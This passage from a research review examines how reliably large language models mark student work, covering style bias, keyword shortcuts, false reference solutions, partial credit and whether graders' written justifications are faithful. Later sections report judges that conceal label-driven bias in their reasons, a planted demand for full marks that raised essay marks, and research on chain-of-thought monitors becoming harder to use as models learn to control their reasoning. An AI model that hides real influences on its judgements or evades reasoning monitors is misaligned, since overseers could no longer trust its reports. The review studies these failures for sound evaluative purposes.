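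Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got nearly the opposite result. They work for Acuity Insights. In the company's test, students describe how they would handle difficult situations, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project. The test is meant to measure skills like collaboration, not writing. GPT-5 family models check each response for relevant features, and a separate statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real responses and rescored them.

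| Change to the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added that restates the scenario | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| Rewritten in much simpler language | 2.89 |
| Matched to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

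Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer without raising the score, and repeating the whole response lowered it. In earlier research that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same repetition raised scores from an older kind of system by almost one point on a six-point scale. Spelling errors had little effect until the text was close to unreadable.

The last two rows are less reassuring than Walsh and Ivan suggest. A response to the wrong question kept about 65% of its score above the minimum when both questions tested the same skill. Some of that credit may be deserved, since a good general point about teamwork can apply to several situations. But the result also suggests that students could earn a decent score by describing collaboration in general terms without addressing the question.

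The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict. Walsh and Ivan used newer models, shorter responses and a system that extracts features before scoring them. They also tested only one system, a commercial product their employer designed to ignore writing quality. Together, the experiments show that sensitivity to style is not inevitable, but that telling a model to ignore style may not be enough to remove it.

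### Keywords and mark schemes

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) at the University of Georgia looked for keyword shortcuts in an earlier generation of models. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, they asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write mark schemes for 12 middle-school science questions. They compared its rules with those written by human experts, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

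Mixtral averaged 0.66 when given the human mark schemes for the other 11 questions as examples. Also giving it a general description of good and bad answers to the question raised the average to 0.75, but giving it up to five marked student answers instead of the description lowered the average to 0.35. For the question about heating water, the marked answers led Mixtral to write rules that depended only on whether the student showed the water molecules, or their kinetic energy, before and after heating, so a student could satisfy them without explaining how heating changes the molecules' movement.

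Wu and colleagues then had Mixtral mark 100 answers to each question using different mark schemes.

| Mark scheme | F1 | Marks that matched the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8% |
| Written by human experts | 1 | 50.4% |
| Written by Mixtral, with a general description | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| Written by Mixtral, with marked answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |

Each question had two or three possible marks, with equal numbers of answers at each level. Guessing would have marked at least a third of them correctly, so without a mark scheme Mixtral did little or no better than chance. The human mark schemes raised its accuracy considerably. But the keyword-based schemes did almost as well, as one would expect if students who mention the right words usually understand the science.

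The study does not show how Mixtral normally marks. Mixtral wrote the rules when asked, and the researchers did not check whether each mark followed from them.

Mark schemes made much less difference to the newer models in the OpRaise study. Adding the university's full mark scheme to the prompt left Claude and GPT about as accurate as before, and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. But the Georgia schemes stated what an answer to a particular question had to explain, whereas university schemes describe general qualities, such as command of the material, which a current model may already associate with good essays. The OpRaise result therefore shows that adding a mark scheme to the prompt doesn't always improve the marks, but not that these models ignore criteria.

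If a grader depends on keywords, replacing them with synonyms should lower its marks. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5-72B, using software to alter answers from SciEntsBank, the public collection of science answers, in several ways. Swapping in synonyms reduced agreement with the official labels more than any other change, while paraphrasing had almost no effect.

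This is weak evidence of a keyword shortcut, as Deng and colleagues' examples show. One student correctly wrote that the motor would go on. The software changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the model rightly marked it wrong. In another answer, the substitutions produced phrases like "none others them same materials". At least some of the marks were therefore lost because of bad synonyms, and the result for paraphrases suggests that the model could recognise a correct idea in different words.

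In a separate test, Deng and colleagues replaced whole answers with the single word "solution". The model usually rejected it but gave it full credit in 4.6% of cases and partial credit in another 5%. In one case, the model credited the student with an explanation about equal concentrations that appeared nowhere in the answer.

### The case for AI judges

The company No More Marking has human and AI judges compare pairs of scripts, and an algorithm turns their decisions into a scale. The company argues that its AI judges value the same things as people. It recommends leaving 90% of the decisions to AI, which still lets people see every essay twice.

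Without a mark scheme, human judgement is the standard, so agreement with people matters more as evidence of validity. In *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), two of the company's leaders report that its AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of pairs of creative writing, compared with about 85% for two humans. When they split schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results correlated from one session to the next to a similar degree in both groups. AI judges' scores for Australian pupils in years 2 to 6 also rose quickly at first and more slowly later, as expected.

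Christodoulou and Wheadon accept that a perfectly reliable judge could be measuring nothing but length. Their evidence makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Older children generally write more, so a word count would also tend to rise with age, and children who write a lot in one session may well do so in the next. Even the agreement between judges is hard to interpret without knowing how well length alone would predict their decisions. On the American essays, choosing the longer of two would match the human order about 77% of the time, by a rough calculation from the correlation of 0.73. The figure for No More Marking's pupils could be higher or lower, and the company could calculate it from its own data.

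No More Marking's reviews of disagreements between human and AI judges are better evidence against a crude shortcut, such as preferring longer work. Christodoulou reads the essays on which the judges differ most, and reports that most of these cases come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* attributes all the really big disagreements, among nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, to human error, but reports that the AI made some smaller errors. If the AI judges simply preferred longer work, some of the biggest disagreements should involve long, empty essays. However, a review of disagreements cannot reveal a preference that the human judges share, and the company is assessing its own product.

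Comparing scripts side by side may also introduce biases. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. The models showed more dialect bias when they compared the tweets than when they rated each one separately. The models were judging traits of the writers, not the quality of schoolwork, so the result may not carry over to essays.

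Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges into giving undeserved top marks but hasn't found any. The company could test this more systematically by padding some essays, rewriting others in plainer language or another dialect, and having both human and AI judges compare them with the originals.

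## Whether the grader checks the student's working

In maths and science, many marks depend on the student's working. A grader can award them by checking the working or by matching it against a reference solution. The two methods often give the same mark, but their marks differ when a student does something unusual.

### Checking and matching

To check a solution, a marker works out whether each line follows from the question and the lines before it. At the first line that doesn't, the marker has to decide what marks the later work can still earn. Suppose a student simplifying 16/64 divides the top and bottom by 4, wrongly writes 4/14, and then halves this to 2/7. The only mistake is 64 ÷ 4 = 14. The halving is correct, and many mark schemes would credit it under a rule examiners call "error carried forward". The grading prompt in *PhysScope* (2026), a test of models' physics reasoning, includes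 this rule, along with instructions not to penalise one arithmetic error repeatedly and never to reconstruct work that isn't on the page.

A marker who checks the working also has to accept valid methods that the mark scheme does not list. A student might simplify 16/64 by halving the top and bottom four times, writing 8/32, 4/16, 2/8 and 1/4. The student never identifies 16 as a common factor, but halving four times is the same as dividing by 16.

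Matching means looking for features that the student's work shares with a reference solution. A grader that looks for the common factor 16 rightly refuses method marks to the student who struck out the sixes, but it also refuses them to the student who halved four times. It does not distinguish the invalid method from the valid one.

Researchers can test whether a grader checks the working or only matches the final answer by giving it solutions with wrong working and a correct answer. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) generates these automatically. In one of its examples, a solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 goes wrong at 2x = −10 and ends with x = −5. A "tricky" solution, as the researchers call it, keeps the invalid step but gives the correct answer, which here would be x = −6. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), also led by Yeadon, asks models to find the first false step in a physics solution,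 even if the final answer is correct.

### Giving the grader a false reference

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether models mark by matching answers to the reference solution, and did so by changing the reference instead of the student's work. They used 1,151 questions from GCSE and A-level physics papers and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark served as the gold mark. Five models then marked the answers without a reference, with the official solution, and with a false one. A model produced the false solutions by altering the official answer, for example by flipping its sign or making it ten times too large.

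In the table, error is the average gap from the gold mark as a share of the marks available.

| Model | Error, no reference | Error, official | Error, false | Rank correlation, no reference | Rank correlation, official | Rank correlation, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
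| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Average of the five marks | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With the official solution, the models came fairly close to the human markers, whose marks differed from the majority mark by 5.1%. Every model was much less accurate with the false solution than with no reference. Accuracy fell most on the 652 answers that deserved full marks. Without a reference, the models' error on these was about 4% to 12%, but with the false solution they withheld roughly 29% to 60% of the marks. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave 0 to a fully correct answer.

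The false reference answer affected the rank order less than the marks themselves. If the models had only compared final answers with the false one, nearly all answers would have scored 0, whether right or wrong, and the rank correlation would have been close to zero. They must also have used something else, such as the working or their own knowledge of physics. They could still tell better answers from worse ones, but they relied on the reference when choosing how many marks to give.

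The prompt partly encouraged this by telling the models to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict, although it also told them to credit a clearly correct alternative method. The models had to reply with only a mark, so they could not write out the physics. In a pilot, letting DeepSeek reason in writing first reduced its errors, both with the official solution and with no reference. The experiment therefore shows how these models mark when asked for a number straight away, and they might defer less to the supplied solution if they could work through the question first.

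Yeadon and colleagues regard the accuracy they measured as an upper bound on what a school or university could expect, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

Even a correct reference solution can make a grader less likely to accept a right answer in a different form, although it helps the grader spot wrong numbers. Without a reference, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given 0, including one that left out air pressure when calculating the force on the bottom of a swimming pool. With the official solution, that number fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave 0 rose from 9 to 12. One answer they wrongly rejected was 9.361 yards, where the reference had 9.4.

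The researchers also tested the models on 771 questions from Durham University exams, for which they had no official solutions to provide. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, and the academics who set the questions had marked them. The average of the five models' marks was off by 21.6% of the marks available, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Errors tended to be larger on questions worth more marks, which usually have more working to check.

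On essays, the models' ranking was almost unrelated to the human ranking. The models marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. The rank correlation between their average mark and the human average was 0.09 without guidance, −0.04 with the marking guidance, and 0.03 with guidance and marked examples. The examples cut the average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, mainly by pulling the models' marks towards the human average. The five human markers also barely agreed with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. With human marks this unreliable, even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only about 0.4, by a rough calculation, so the test is weak evidence of whether the models can judge physics essays. On scientific graphs, where markers can look for clear axes, units and labels, the models' rank correlations with human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91.

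### Comparing a grader's steps with a teacher's

The Durham study compared marks, so it gave only indirect evidence of what the graders had done with the working. *EduMARS* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the steps in the working. The researchers collected 4,501 handwritten answers from more than 100 students in two mock versions of China's college entrance exam, covering eight subjects. Ten experienced teachers picked out the key steps in each answer, marked each step and wrote down the reason for the mark.

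Models received the question, the standard answer and an image of the student's answer, and had to produce the same kind of breakdown. The researchers counted a step as matching only if the model identified the same step, gave a similar reason and awarded the same mark. Five other teachers did the task with the same material.

The researchers then tried to improve the models' marking by having them write a mark scheme for each question before marking the student's answer. The model lists the key ideas in the question and its standard solution, uses them to search a database of expert knowledge for common mistakes and their penalties, and then writes a step-by-step mark scheme. For a question about a block on a conveyor belt, the search finds a warning that students often assume friction slows the block down, and a rule that this mistake earns 0 for the step. The mark scheme for this question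 also allows two methods of finding the block's speed.

| Grader | Rank correlation with gold marks | Average error (share of marks) | Match with teachers' steps (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.95 | 9.2% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 19.1% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 with its own mark scheme | 0.83 | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 20.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with its own mark scheme | 0.84 | 8.8% | 0.61 |

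Using the mark schemes they had built, both models had a slightly smaller average error than the teachers, but their steps matched the gold steps much less often. Someone who saw only the average error would conclude that these models marked like teachers.

A low match does not prove that a model ignored the working. The models never saw the teachers' mark scheme, so they had to guess how the teachers had divided the solution and how many marks each part carried. In maths and science, the text of the step also had to match exactly. The teachers who did the same task probably knew the conventions of these exams, which would help explain why a mark scheme improved the models' results so much.

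The models' mistakes support this interpretation. The most common mistake was to pick out something in the student's work that corresponded to none of the teachers' steps. When a model did find the right step, it gave the wrong number of marks more often than a wrong reason. Bad handwriting seems to have been a smaller problem, since adding a machine-read transcript raised the match for another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, only from 0.25 to 0.27.

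### Finding the wrong line

A simpler test is to ask a model which line is wrong. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025), in *MathEDU*, had six university students write out solutions to word problems at about the level of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. This produced 4,048 usable solutions. Three experts in maths education identified the equations where students had gone wrong.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was good at judging whether a solution was correct, with an F1 score of 0.95. But it identified the same wrong equation as the experts in only 42% of the incorrect solutions. In one problem from the collection, a train travelling at 46 km/h takes 144 seconds to pass another of equal length travelling at 36 km/h, and the student must find the length of each train. The student correctly calculates that the faster train gains 400 metres, but gives this as the answer.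 The 400 metres is the combined length of both trains, so each is 200 metres long. A grader that checks only the arithmetic would miss this error, because every calculation is right.

In some of its failures, o1-mini reported errors that weren't there. When a student had stopped before the end, the experts usually marked no equation as wrong, but the model often named one anyway. A student who received this feedback might doubt a correct step.

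Giving a reference solution to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, raised its F1 score for judging correctness from 0.67 to 0.77, but cut its success at naming the wrong equation from 28% to 12%. GPT-3.5 also got better at the first task and slightly worse at the second, while the larger Llama 3 70B got slightly worse at both. A reference contains the right answer, which is often enough to reject a wrong one, but it doesn't show where a student who used a different method made a mistake. Hsu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that differences in format made the reference hard to compare with the student's work. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

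Newer models have done much better under easier conditions. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used models to judge the reasoning in solutions to recent Chinese high-school exam questions. They prompted the judge to go through a solution sentence by sentence, compare it with an expert's, and report whether it contains any of three kinds of error: misreading the question, making an unsupported assumption, or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. If an error causes later ones, the judge must count only the original.

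Two PhD students looked for the same errors in a sample of the solutions. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance but counts all disagreements equally. Kappa was 0.82 for GPT-5 alone and 0.87 for a panel of models, compared with 0.92 between the two PhD students. The GPT-5 figure may be too high, because the researchers also report raw agreement of 82%, and correcting for chance should have produced a lower figure.

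These results show that models can find faulty reasoning well when they have a reliable solution and clear instructions. But they judged work written by other models, not by students, so they did not have to deal with handwriting, crossings-out or half-finished ideas. They also only had to say whether each kind of error was present, which is easier than identifying the line where it occurs.

### Deciding what partial work is worth

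A grader that finds the first error still has to decide how much credit the student deserves. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, studied this decision on a university discrete mathematics exam. Six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini marked 28 students' answers to seven questions on topics such as proofs, probability and shortest paths.

The models first graded under a strict policy that required explicit evidence and complete justification. This was too harsh on partly correct reasoning, so Sapkota and Murshed added a lenient policy, which credited valid ideas even if the notation or wording was poor. The lenient policy reduced every model's average error. On single questions, the errors fell from 2.2–2.5 marks to 1.9–2.1. On the whole exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0, the lowest of any model.

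Marking leniently did not always help the models separate strong students from weak ones. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, while the correlations for Claude Opus 4.7 and both versions of ChatGPT barely changed. With 28 students, part of that fall could be chance. Leniency mostly raised marks that had been too low, and there is no sign that it made the models better at recognising which working deserved credit.

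Even the best average error is large for this exam. The human totals spanned only about 30 marks. If they followed a bell curve, giving every student the average total would have been off by about 6 marks on average, less than the best model's 8.0. No model matched the human graders' mark exactly on more than 22% of answers, averaged over the questions. Sapkota and Murshed compared only marks, so their results cannot show whether the models misread the working or understood it and valued it differently.

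A strict grader may reject a sound argument because the student left out an obvious step, while a lenient one may fill in the missing step and give the student credit for it. Sapkota and Murshed therefore recommend that a lenient grader award credit only when it can point to the part of the answer that earned it.

### Methods that nobody foresaw

Partial credit is especially hard to award when a student tries an unfamiliar method and doesn't finish. The marker has to work out whether the method would have succeeded and how far the student had got. *RefGrader* (2025), a study of grading for competition proofs, points out that being able to solve the problem another way isn't enough for a model to grade such an attempt. Models marked nearly complete proofs more accurately than weaker proofs. Using several reference solutions in a multi-step grading procedure gave substantially better results,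 presumably because one of them was more likely to resemble the student's approach.

A marker also has to tell an unusual method from an invalid one. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for invalid shortcuts in models' own solutions to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. They classed 8.2% to 44.1% of the solutions with correct answers as shortcuts, depending on the model. A common shortcut was to guess a formula and check only that it fitted the question. These figures are rough, because on a sample labelled by human experts, the panel of judging models found only 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

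What counts as a shortcut is open to dispute. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. A model estimated how large the primes must be, tested numbers in that range and found the right six. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model searched instead of using the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the six primes to get the original number proves that the answer is right. Whether a student should get full marks for this depends on whether the question asked for the primes or for a particular way of finding them. A mark scheme can settle that, but a grader cannot work it out from the mathematics alone.

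### Does being able to solve a problem mean being able to mark it?

The best models now solve mathematics far harder than anything in a school exam, and being able to solve a problem helps a model mark it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) compared maths tutors based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, using worked solutions from a public benchmark. The GPT-5 tutor was better both at solving the problems and at assessing the steps. A tutor that had solved a problem was also more likely to assess someone else's solution correctly, but was far from certain to do so. Assessing was harder than solving, especially when the solution contained an error.

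This makes sense because someone solving a problem can choose a convenient method, while a marker has to follow the student's. A model that can solve the train problem can mark 400 metres wrong by comparing it with its own answer of 200. To mark the working, it also has to identify that the student understood relative speed but forgot that the distance covers both trains.

The models showed a different weakness when they were given false reference solutions. They withheld many of the marks for fully correct answers, even though they could recognise most of those answers as correct without a reference. They therefore knew the physics and could apply it to someone else's answer. A model that is better at physics might make the same mistake if it also treats the reference as the authority and gives a mark without working through the answer.

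Real mark schemes sometimes contain errors too. To find them before marking starts, a teacher or exam board could have a model answer each question without seeing the mark scheme, then look into any answers that differ from the scheme's.

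## Whether the written justification explains the mark

A grader can write a convincing justification for a mark without having checked the student's working. Teachers and students often have only that justification to judge the mark by, so they need to know whether the stated reasons produced the mark.

### Plausible and faithful justifications

A justification is plausible if it convinces a reader who knows the script and the mark scheme, and anyone can judge that by reading it. To judge whether it is also faithful, we need to know what mark the model would have given if the script had been different, and we cannot learn that from reading alone.

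Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish unsound explanations, which cite something that had no influence on the answer, from incomplete ones, which leave out something that did. They reproduce an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, experience and problem-solving skills, but never gender. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and only comparing the two versions suggests that it left gender out.

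Research on essay grading often measures plausibility or something close to it. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), GPT-4o compared a small grader's justifications with those of the larger model that taught it, and rated the small grader's at least as accurate in 66.7% of cases. *Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (2024) uses "faithfulness" to mean how well other models can predict human marks from the justifications alone. Most predicted the marks over 80% as well as they did from the essays themselves. The justifications therefore contain a lot of information about the essays, but a grader could write equally informative ones after choosing its marks by essay length.

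### Which comes first, the mark or the justification

A justification written after the mark cannot have influenced it. Ormerod and Kwako fully separated the two steps in *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024). They trained four small models to output only a mark, then used a second prompt to show the model its mark and ask why it had given it. For short answers, they also began the model's reply with "The response was given a score of 1 because". A model can answer such a prompt whatever mark it contains. Researchers could insert a mark that the model never gave and see whether it justifies that mark just as readily.

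In one question, students had to choose a colour for a doghouse. They earned one point for describing how the colour would affect the inside and another for using results from an experiment. A student wrote that black would make the doghouse warmer but did not mention the experiment, and earned 1 out of 2. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, correctly gave these reasons for the mark. Llama 3 incorrectly wrote that the student had not made clear whether black would make the doghouse warmer or colder, and it did not mention the experiment. Neither explanation could have affected the mark, which had already been given.

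Even if the justification comes first, the model may already favour a mark after reading the script, and the reasons may not change it. Lanham and colleagues introduced ways of testing this in 2023, including making a model answer before it has finished reasoning. The *EDIT* project with AQA applies a similar test to marks. If a model gives 1 out of 3 a probability of 95% before it writes its first reason, and that probability stays the same to the end, the reasons probably had little effect on the mark. The mark can also contradict the reasons, as on the computer vision exam, where rationales listed partial credit for submissions marked 0.

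Reasoning models add a complication, because they may write pages of reasoning before the mark and a short justification for the teacher after it. The reasoning could have affected the mark, but the justification came too late to do so.

### Removing the cited evidence

Researchers can test a justification by removing the evidence it cites and seeing whether the mark changes. The test has four steps:

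1. Have the grader mark the script several times, and note which evidence its justifications cite.
2. Remove or change one piece of that evidence, and leave the rest of the script as it was.
3. Have the grader mark the new version in a fresh conversation, where it cannot see its earlier mark.
4. Repeat this with something the justification does not cite, for comparison.

In the 16/64 example, grader B gave 1 out of 3. It wrote that the correct answer earned a mark, and that striking out the sixes earned none because it is not division. The table compares what B should do if these reasons determined its mark with what two graders that use shortcuts should do.

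| Version of the script | Grader B, if faithful | Looks only at the answer | Gives 1 to any short script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer changed to 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Striking-out removed, answer kept | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Striking-out replaced by dividing top and bottom by 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Changing the answer distinguishes B from the grader that gives 1 to any short script. Removing the striking-out doesn't distinguish them, even though B cites it, because a script with no working also earns no method marks. To test a reason for withholding marks, researchers have to supply what was missing, as in the last row. Deleting the answer would also be a poor test, because striking out the sixes leaves a 1 over a 4 on the page, so the answer would still be visible.

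A grader can pass a test that changes the answer by looking only at the answer and giving that as its reason, so passing does not show that the marking is sound.

If the mark changes, the evidence affected it, but not necessarily for the stated reason. Deleting a paragraph removes its argument but also shortens the essay, which is why the comparison in step 4 matters. If the mark stays the same, the grader may have ignored the evidence, or the rest of the essay may have been enough to earn the same mark. An essay with four good examples might keep its mark after losing any one of them, even if the grader counted all four. Whole-number marks can also hide small effects, so it helps to record the model's probability for each mark when available.

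### Planting an irrelevant cue

Removing cited evidence can reveal unsound reasons but not missing ones. To find those, researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the justification mentions it:

1. Have the grader mark the script several times without any cue.
2. Add a line such as "A previous marker gave this script 3 out of 3", and in another version "0 out of 3".
3. Have the grader mark each version in a fresh conversation, and compare the marks.
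4. Wherever the mark moved towards the cue, check whether the justification mentions it.

Suppose grader B gives the 16/64 script 1 mark without a cue and 3 marks with the first cue, and justifies the 3 by writing that the student removed a common factor. The student's work is the same both times, so if this happens repeatedly, the cue raised the mark and B's justification doesn't mention it. The justification would be faithful if B wrote that it was following the previous marker.

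If the mark stays at 1, this cue had no visible effect, but the grader might still be marking by length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) therefore treats stability under such cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A failed test shows that the grader's justifications can leave out a real influence on the mark, but it doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary scripts, which contain no planted cue.

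Karjus and colleagues ran the first half of this test. They planted a demand for full marks in Estonian essays, which raised the marks GPT-4.1 gave. The second half would be to search the model's written reasons for any mention of that demand.

### What written reasoning reveals in current models

Most research on faithfulness concerns models answering questions, not marking. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that hidden cues could sway a model's answer without appearing in its step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length also often used hints in the prompt without mentioning them.

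Luo and colleagues repeated the hint test on two small models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They added a remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer to the suggested one, Qwen's explanation mentioned the hint in 22.5% of cases and Gemma's in 12%, after an adjustment for answers that changed by chance. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the hint still changed some answers, and the explanations then mentioned it in 1.9% of cases for Qwen and in none for Gemma. This matters for marking because prompts often tell a grader what to ignore. The models that Jadhav and colleagues told to ignore writing style still deducted marks for it, and such an instruction may also make a grader less likely to acknowledge the deduction.

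Luo and colleagues propose making explanations more faithful by changing the answer instead of the explanation. A second model deletes from the prompt everything that the explanation did not credit, and the first model answers again. The correlation between how much each part of the prompt affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. In marking, the method could remove a student's name or a previous mark. It would work less well for length or style, which are properties of the whole script, and deleting every sentence that a justification leaves out would change the essay being marked.

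Written reasoning can be useful even if it is not fully faithful. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Reasoning can also be easy to read without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer, and treats faithfulness as a separate matter.

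Newer models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

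This problem is likely to appear in school marking. If a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard physics problem, what it writes has to include at least some of the reasoning it used. It probably does not need to write anything to see that 16/64 is 1/4, so it can decide on a mark first and then add reasons that played no part in the decision.

Training may also be able to make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards models for reasoning that is informative about their final output. This helped in all three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing, including one that had been trained against a monitor. In other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But informative reasoning is not always faithful. A grader that opened with "this looks like 1 out of 3" would make its mark easy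 to predict without revealing how it arrived at that mark.

### Tests on model judges and graders

Few researchers have run these tests on models that mark student work. There is more evidence on models that judge other kinds of text.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They gave the texts false labels, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is how many percentage points more often a model chose the first text when that text, rather than the second, carried the favoured label.

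| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | −3 | 46% |

For GPT-4o, the labels must have changed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs of answers, yet none of its reasons mentioned them. In the last row, Qwen's reasons often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although ethnicity had almost no overall effect on its verdicts. An auditor who read only the reasons would have missed GPT-4o's bias and might have suspected Qwen of a bias that barely showed in its choices.

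An earlier experiment, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned the labels in their reasons. The models in both studies are now old, and the prompt listed the verdict before the reason. A current model that reasons first might do better.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether the order of reasons and verdict matters. Five small open-weight models compared two summaries of a document, mostly paraphrases by the same model. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, then told the judges that the labels were the wrong way round. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Naming the criteria in the prompt hardly helped, possibly because the prompt, as printed in the paper, still puts the verdict first.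 In a third version, the judges had to write notes with quotations for each criterion, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score from the notes alone. With this version, they changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases.

Most of the judges' mistakes here occurred on pairs that were nearly equal in quality. With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges almost never called a tie, so when labels were added, the judges had almost no other difference to go on. With locked notes, they called a tie in at least 82% of cases. The experiment supports collecting evidence before the verdict, but it probably overstates how much this would help on scripts that really differ in quality.

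Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) applied the evidence-removal test in education, though to teaching rather than student work. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, they had models score transcripts of maths lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback, and asked each model for the ten sentences that had influenced the score most. Deleting these sentences one at a time changed the scores little and inconsistently. Deleting sentences picked by SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score, had larger and more consistent effects.

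This comparison somewhat disadvantages the language models. The researchers used SHAP to explain smaller models they had trained for the task, which give decimal scores that can show small changes. The language models chose their ten sentences in response to a separate prompt. A 15-minute transcript can also contain over 200 sentences, so removing ten should not much change a score based on the whole lesson. Still, a teacher who believed those ten sentences had decided the score would usually have been wrong.

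The most encouraging result on essays comes from an older paper. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) altered features of essays that a mark scheme assesses, such as grammar, vocabulary and coherence, and checked whether the marks and feedback changed in response. Language models agreed with human marks less well than smaller trained models did, but they responded to the alterations more as human experts would, and their feedback could pick up the changes. This suggests that the feedback is at least about the essay being marked. To show that it also explains the mark, the feedback and the mark would have to change together on each script.

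### Do human markers explain their marks any better?

Human markers also often decide on a mark before writing the comments. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements and tend to offer plausible reasons instead. If so, it seems unfair to demand faithful justifications only from language models.

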